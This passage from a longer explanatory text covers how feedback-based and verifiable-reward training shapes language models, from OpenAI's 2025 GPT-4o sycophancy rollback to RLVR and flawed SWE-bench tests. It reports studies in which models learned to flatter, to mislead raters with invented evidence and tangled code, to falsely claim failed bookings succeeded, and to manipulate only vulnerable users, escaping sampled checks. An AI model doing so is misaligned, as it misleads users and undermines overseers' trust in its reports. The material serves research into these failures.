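The best-known failure began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The updated model was noticeably more prone to *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the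 model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

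Adding a new reward can weaken an older one's influence even if the older one's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, and the thumbs reward scores it two points above. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher overall.

Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported that the sycophancy seemed to stem from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI didn't describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

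OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it ran before launch measured sycophancy. In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Such trials track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was using thumbs ratings both to train the model and to check it. If people approve of flattery, a model that flatters more will pass.

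Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the live trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But Meta's heart team warned that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to predict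 from individual answers.

OpenAI has since said little about how it trains on such feedback. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain the change. It also said that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, though people may also return to a chatbot because it agrees with them.

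Users' behaviour still influenced ChatGPT in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. The company trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which answers they prefer and measured correctness. This training affects which model answers but does not directly change what that model has learned to write.

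OpenAI also changed course in response to complaints. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an announcement that the company was making GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too formal. OpenAI said in the announcement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. According to TechRadar, the company brought GPT-4o back for a few months to pacify users who missed it, and retired it permanently in February 2026.

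### What users know that judges miss

There is still a good case for learning from users. The assistant is supposed to serve them, and they may find out whether an answer worked, which a rater or AI judge often can't tell from the text.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether this information is useful. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard prompts, mainly about code, mathematics and logic, and had another model plant an error in each answer in four ways. In one example, the error removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. Two models then tried to improve each flawed answer, once with a simulated user's comment on how to fix it and once without. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which the user had complained.

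| Model revising the answer | Planted errors fixed: without comment | Planted errors fixed: with comment | Real complaints resolved: without comment | Real complaints resolved: with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

A bare statement that the answer was wrong, the closest the experiment came to a thumbs-down, produced about a third of the improvement that a full explanation did.

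An AI judge often failed to choose the better answer. The researchers took the cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare it with the revision made without the comment. For planted errors, the judge preferred the corrected answer 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 80.9% when Qwen had. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. Ties counted as failures. When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the answer without the error at least 96.6% of the time. It could detect the errors, but often missed them when the answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without comments contained a larger share of stylistic changes, which the judge tended to favour.

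The results for planted errors are more reliable because human annotators agreed closely with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. That check also asked whether a revision had addressed the user's complaint, which clearly favors the model that had read it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already excluded just over half of the real comments, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, because they did not apply to everyone who might ask the same question. They trained no model on the feedback, so the experiment shows that comments contain information a judge can miss, but not that training on thumbs ratings would teach a model that information.

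Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give an explicit rating. They looked for a signal that everyone produces, and recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. A reward model that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the movements raised accuracy to 64%. Mouse data could reduce the bias that comes from learning only from users who choose to give ratings, but these workers had chosen topics they didn't know well, so their preferences may be a poor guide to which answers were correct.

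### Thanks for a failed attempt

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly learns from reactions. Each day the model attempted tasks for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study included 127 training runs, some lasting a simulated year, with models of 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights.

The first tasks came from a simulated online shop. When the judge was given the true outcome, the smaller model's score rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after one week but 27 after two weeks.

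Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model, the judge, which read the users' reactions. In one version of the experiment, scores in three of five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night because simulated users were polite about failures. One shopper wanted loafers, and the model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying before leaving. The judge counted this as full approval, so the model trained on the failure.

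An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the scores of runs that learned from true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Clear verdicts were rare, so the runs using this judge learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp did not establish whether this scarcity caused the decline.

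Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know the result. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the model for bookings it had got wrong. In about 80% of the conversations the judge accepted, the model had failed the task. On airline tasks, the larger model's success rate fell from 25% to 2% over 30 days, while in runs that learned from true outcomes it rose from 28% to 35%. Across all the customer-service tasks, success rates fell in both groups, to 4% and 13% respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant with only three runs in each group.

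The models were tiny, all the users were simulated, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase. But real users, like the simulated airline customers, often rate an answer before they have acted on it, and they may not discover a wrong booking until they reach the airport. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning goods or cancelling bookings, but has not yet tested this.

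## Does training on approval produce flattery?

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o and Meta's with hearts both suggest that a model trained to win approval will learn to flatter. The argument has three premises:

1. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones.
2. Reward models trained on their ratings learn this preference.
3. Training a policy to score well on the reward model amplifies it.

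### Agreement that isn't sycophantic

A model can agree with a user, or be pleasant, without being sycophantic, as long as accuracy and the user's interests don't suffer.

Suppose a user says they boil eggs for two minutes to get a firm yolk. A polite model might soften the correction by saying that eggs are easy to misjudge, but it would still mention that a firm yolk takes about ten minutes. A sycophantic model would leave out the correction and say that two minutes sounds fine.

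In a second conversation, the model recommends eight minutes and the user objects. If the user explains that they live at 3,000 metres, where water boils at about 90°C, the model should suggest a longer time. If the user only asks "Are you sure?", the model has no new information and therefore no reason to switch to five minutes.

Suppose a beginner asks whether to send a first short story to a magazine. An honest, encouraging reply might praise the dialogue but say that the ending needs another draft. Calling the story ready would please the writer more, but the magazine would probably reject it. Researchers can check for flattery by changing only who the user says wrote the story. The model's tone may change, but its opinion of the ending shouldn't. This check misses a model that flatters everybody equally, so researchers also need an independent judgement of the story.

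Many studies count all agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only *inappropriate agreement*, where the model agrees with something it should have corrected or qualified. Its automatic grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 answers.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

Much of the later work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

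All five assistants had trained on human feedback, so these results can't show whether the feedback caused the flattery. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters favoured truthful answers too.

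Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the exercise on three collections of comparisons, but separated justified from unjustified agreement. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| Collection | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
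| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest and partly reflect a preference for agreeing with users who are right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters, who were rating answers to their own questions, favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that people rating answers to their own questions produce more sycophantic reward models, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will rate a correction lower. The table fits that conjecture but doesn't establish it, because the collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

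If most users in the data are right, agreement with the user is usually justified and predicts the ratings well. A reward model may then learn to favor agreement instead of checking whether the user's claim is true.

The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises an experiment with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants felt surer that they were right and were less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again, so they would probably have rewarded it with a thumbs up at the end of the conversation.

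### Whether reward models learn it

To test the second premise, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score replies to them. It scored a sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the corrections were so bare and each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as judged by a similar reward model. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

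Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Reward models therefore learn to favour agreement, but they favoured the correction on most of these prompts.

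Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. With values picked at random, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

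### When a higher score means a worse answer

The third premise depends on *over-optimisation*, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its score, the "gold" score, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a policy against each of these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

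Simple formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Then

- gold score = d(a − b·d) when software picks the best of n answers
- gold score = d(a − b·log d) in reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. Take the first formula with invented values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b. Picking the best of about 1,400 answers gives the highest gold score, 1.25. Picking the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16, although the proxy scores those answers higher.

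If the proxy's errors were ordinary random ones, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. A fall means that the errors are of a worse kind, for example larger on the unusual answers that training pushes the model towards. More comparisons and larger proxies gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

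Over-optimisation can take forms other than flattery. In Meta's version 12, one visible sign was emojis. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does lead to flattery. For the best policy under a KL penalty, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than correcting ones, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

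This average gives great weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects the user otherwise. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the rest are unusually charming and score 3. The agreeing answers average only 0.3, so light training, with β at 10, reduces agreement slightly, to 48%. Stronger training, with β at 0.5, raises agreement to 85%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are then the charming kind. A developer who tried only light training would conclude that the reward model discourages flattery.

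Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of N answers to each prompt. A larger N increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model they compared it with. Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to slant its feedback and repeat users' mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated mistakes less often. Optimising for a reward model's scores can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompt, the reward model and how hard developers optimise.

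### Sycophancy before any ratings

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions to find out where in training sycophancy starts. They found two behaviours with different origins.

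The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model moved toward the suggested option, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training hardly changed which sources had more influence. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so some of this movement isn't deference.

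Post-training can seem to stop models from giving in to users' false claims because it makes the models more confident. If a model favours the right answer by 1 on a log-odds scale, a false claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 changes its answer. If it favours the right answer by 5, the same shift doesn't change its answer, though the claim has influenced it just as much. The extra confidence also makes the model's wrong answers harder to correct.

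The second behaviour is backing down when challenged. After the model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did. Finished assistants abandoned between 6% and 52% of even the correct answers they had held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example conversations backed down most often, and DPO then reduced how often the model did so. In OLMo 2, backing down became more common at every stage of training.

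Example conversations can therefore teach a model to back down before anyone rates its answers, perhaps because the assistants in them often apologise and rarely hold their ground. This doesn't refute the argument about approval, which would hold even if ratings only amplified existing sycophancy. But Tülu 3 shows that training on comparisons between answers can also reduce sycophancy. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights that answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

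### Learning to mislead the rater

Besides agreeing with raters, a model could win approval by making wrong answers look right when raters can't easily tell whether an answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-weight models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on human judgements of such arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other, the model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests.

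The researchers then paid 35 readers to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training had barely improved correctness, but people approved of the answers more often and accepted more of the wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
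|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence from the stories. They also wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed the few tests people tried.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, it cut the stories off so early that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the stories. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, only to sound more convincing. Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Training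 with the Chatbot Arena reward then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model stayed close to chance.

The critics reran only one of Wen's three set-ups, and did so without human judges. Wen's code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics didn't test how much that mattered. Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is a fair reason to hide the story from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer questions about it. Wen's experiment still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model that could improve only by becoming more persuasive. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF leaves a model with no other way to improve.

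### Manipulating the users who allow it

Carroll doesn't doubt the general danger, and had earlier helped lead a study of training on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied their thumbs-up and thumbs-down. There were four kinds of conversation:

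- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful urges. The model learned to encourage violence and drug use.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim success or talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were wondering whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

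The starting model had safety training and rarely did most of these things, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users respond well to honest advice. The rest had background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. A developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little or no change.

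The simulation doesn't show how many real users would reward such advice or how clearly their messages would identify them. The researchers had built the clues into the users' descriptions, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue, however, that only a small minority of users needs to behave this way. The assumption is even easier to meet for bookings, because anyone who can't see that the attempt failed may approve of a false report. Kongsilp's simulated airline customers later approved of such reports.

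### What reduces it

Models flatter and mislead less when their answers are judged more accurately. Sharma and colleagues told a model to write sycophantic replies to the hardest misconceptions, then had Claude 2's reward model pick the best of 4,096. About 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Sycophancy also fell, but by much less, when the conversation given to the reward model included a request for truthful answers. Wen and colleagues found that their models misled people far less often when rewarded for correctness itself. Both results suggest that expert raters would help, though neither study compared experts with ordinary raters.

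Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which is 0.86 in the example with the charming answers and β at 0.5. They haven't tested this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when software picked the best of several answers. The penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement with false claims, and the model may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

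Williams and colleagues had less success. When they mixed safety examples into training, their models scored better on safety tests, but the manipulation hardly decreased. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Explicit tests, like those OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o incident, can stop a release only if they cover the behaviour that training has produced.

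Recent measurements show that flattery is still common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models from seven families agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The *Science* study tested 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on real requests for personal advice. By Lee's reading of the press coverage, people said the user had acted rightly in 39% of cases, and the models said so 49 percentage points more often. In about 2,000 cases where most Reddit commenters had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

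These studies used different questions and definitions, so their figures can't show whether sycophancy is falling. In a test of 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported in October 2026, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different user, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more, even without further training.

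## Training on automatically graded tasks

When a program can check the result of a task, for example by running code or comparing two numbers, developers can use it as the grader instead of human raters and reward models. Flattering answers don't get higher scores from such a program.

A *verifiable reward* is a score that a fixed procedure computes by comparing the result of an attempt with a known answer or by running a check on it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on such scores. Lambert describes the training loop as much the same as in RLHF, with a checking function in place of the reward model. The function usually returns 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. The researchers who named the method first planned to call it reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards, but the final name also covers tasks with more than one correct answer.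 For example, many different programs can compute the Fibonacci numbers, and the same few test cases can check all of them.

### From a bug report to an update

A bug in an invented egg-timer app can illustrate how this training works. A user has complained that the app ignores altitude, so eggs boiled at 3,000 metres come out runny. The app's code sits in a *repository*, which holds a software project's files and a history of every change to them.

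1. Software copies the repository, as it stood before anyone fixed the bug, into a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which the model can run commands without affecting anything outside. The model receives the user's complaint.
2. The model reads files, edits the code and tries it out, then submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. This is one rollout. The software runs several from the same starting point, and they differ because the model samples its tokens.
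3. The grader applies each patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed on the original code and should now pass, such as one that expects a longer boiling time at 3,000 metres. Others passed before and must still pass, such as one that expects eight minutes at sea level.
4. A patch that passes every test earns 1. Any other patch earns 0.
5. A gradient update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

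SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bug reports, uses the same two groups of tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the first group checks whether a patch fixes the problem, and the second checks whether it has broken unrelated code.

Programmers often write tests when they fix a bug, so real software projects can supply automatically graded tasks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 501 billion weights, explains how the company turned such fixes into training tasks. An AI agent studied each repository, worked out how to install and run it, and wrote the grader. The team kept a task only if the grader failed the code before the human fix and passed it afterwards. The team also deleted the repository's later history, which contains the answer, and ran the grader in a separate sandbox that the model couldn't alter. For a second kind of task,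 an agent removed a working feature from a project, and the model had to rebuild it.

Such attempts can be slow. Half of Beam's finished within about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included an attempt that had run for more than six hours. The team kept updating the model while slower attempts were still running, so the model trained on tokens from a version that was on average five updates old. This training is slightly off-policy by the strict definition.

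### Eight attempts, two passes

The update depends on how much better or worse an attempt did than expected. PPO gets the expected score from its value model, while *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) uses the average score of several attempts at the same task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, traces it to a paper on DeepSeekMath, where dropping the value model made training cheaper. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

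advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the altitude bug and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two passing attempts, weighted by 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures, weighted by 0.58. GRPO also clips the updates, as PPO does.

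| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push up and a rare failure a strong push down. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from work that may have taken hours. The same happens if all eight pass. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so the software either skips the group or adds a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.)

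The original version of GRPO also unintentionally favored longer wrong answers over shorter ones. It averages each attempt's loss over its tokens, so it penalizes each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token in a 1,000-token one. According to Verma, work on a later variant, Dr. GRPO, identified and removed this bias.

### Choosing tasks the model can half do

If a model solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. At a 10% success rate, 43% will. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

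To train Beam, Reflection started with several million tasks from public collections, outside suppliers and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. It dropped tasks on which all or most attempts failed, and those on which all or most succeeded. The right selection changes as the model improves. The model could reliably solve about 10% of the programming-contest problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. The team added a harder set of software tasks when the run was 83% complete.

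A task that a model fails on every attempt may be hard or impossible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists many reasons a task can seem harder than it is, including a web page that the model can't open, too little memory in the sandbox, and a time limit suited to a fast language like C++ when the model is writing in Python. For command-line tasks, the team discarded whatever a strong model failed to solve in a set number of tries. The report acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is broken, so this rule probably removes some good tasks at the edge of what models can do.

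The team also removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one. The most likely explanation for such a result is that the answer key is wrong and the weak model happens to make the same mistake.

It also removed questions that are easy to guess. A random guess at a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, or in two of eight attempts on average. GRPO then gives each lucky guess, and the reasoning before it, the same +1.73 as a real solution to the altitude bug. Reflection's team feared that a model trained on such questions would learn to guess instead of working the answer out. The team dropped yes/no and multiple-choice questions, as well as questions whose answers were unusually common across the collection, such as 0, 1 and π.

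Good tasks are valuable partly because developers can reuse them. According to Lambert, a model usually sees each example conversation once or twice in supervised fine-tuning, but in RLVR it may attempt the same few tasks hundreds or thousands of times. The model writes new attempts each time, so repeating a task still produces new training text.

### From Tülu 3 to 100 million rollouts

By 2022, projects such as STaR were using known answers to train models to reason. Tülu 3 gave the method its current name in 2024. It used PPO with a reward for correct answers, and Lambert thinks its most important contribution was doing this without harming the model's other abilities. In his account, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully at scale.

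DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 drew attention for an experimental version called R1-Zero. The company skipped example conversations and applied GRPO directly to a base model, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Researchers disagree about whether gains like this reflect new abilities, and the next section covers the evidence.

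InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,144 prompts. By 2026, training was on a much larger scale. Beam's main run produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 chips, or about 100 attempts at each task left after filtering. Scores were still rising when the run ended. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, Beam solved 35% when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end.

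A model that has had a lot of this training can still gain from more. Cognition, which makes coding agents, started from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights whose developers had already trained it extensively on coding tasks by reinforcement learning. Cognition reports in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that its own reinforcement learning added five or six points on many benchmarks.

### Correct patches that fail

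Automated tests can be wrong even though a program applies them consistently. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts screen an older benchmark for unfair tests, which left 500 problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 tries. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

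In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One problem came from a bug report about a diagram-drawing tool that didn't take account of Python's type annotations. The programmer who fixed the bug happened to write a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name isn't in the report, so a patch that fixes the bug without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

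In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking behavior the task didn't describe. For example, one report described a single missing solution in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The human programmer had fixed that bug and two others together, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult. OpenAI did not audit the others, and the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers look at 31 failed patches for 27 SWE-bench Verified problems. It found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27. The two results are consistent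 if most failures by ordinary models are real, but broken problems make up a disproportionate share of those that a very good model still fails. As models improve, faulty tests will then cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

Some models passed the broken tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

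A bad test gives a misleading score in a benchmark, but in training it also changes the model. Suppose five of the eight patches for the altitude bug work, but three of those five use a function name that the tests don't expect. Those three get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the patches that fix nothing, and the update makes correct solutions of that kind less likely.

Reflection tried to catch such tasks by having agents check whether the tests were too strict or too lenient. One agent looked for reasonable readings of the task that the tests would reject, and where practical wrote an alternative solution to prove it. Another listed the requirements before seeing the tests, then tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass. A section below covers patches that exploit the tests.

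### Passing patches that nobody would merge

A patch can also fix the bug, pass fair tests and still be bad code. The maintainers of a software project decide whether to *merge* a proposed change, or make it part of the project. METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches written by AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR concluded that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already merged.

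Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not properly fix the bug, despite passing the tests. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, since a human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

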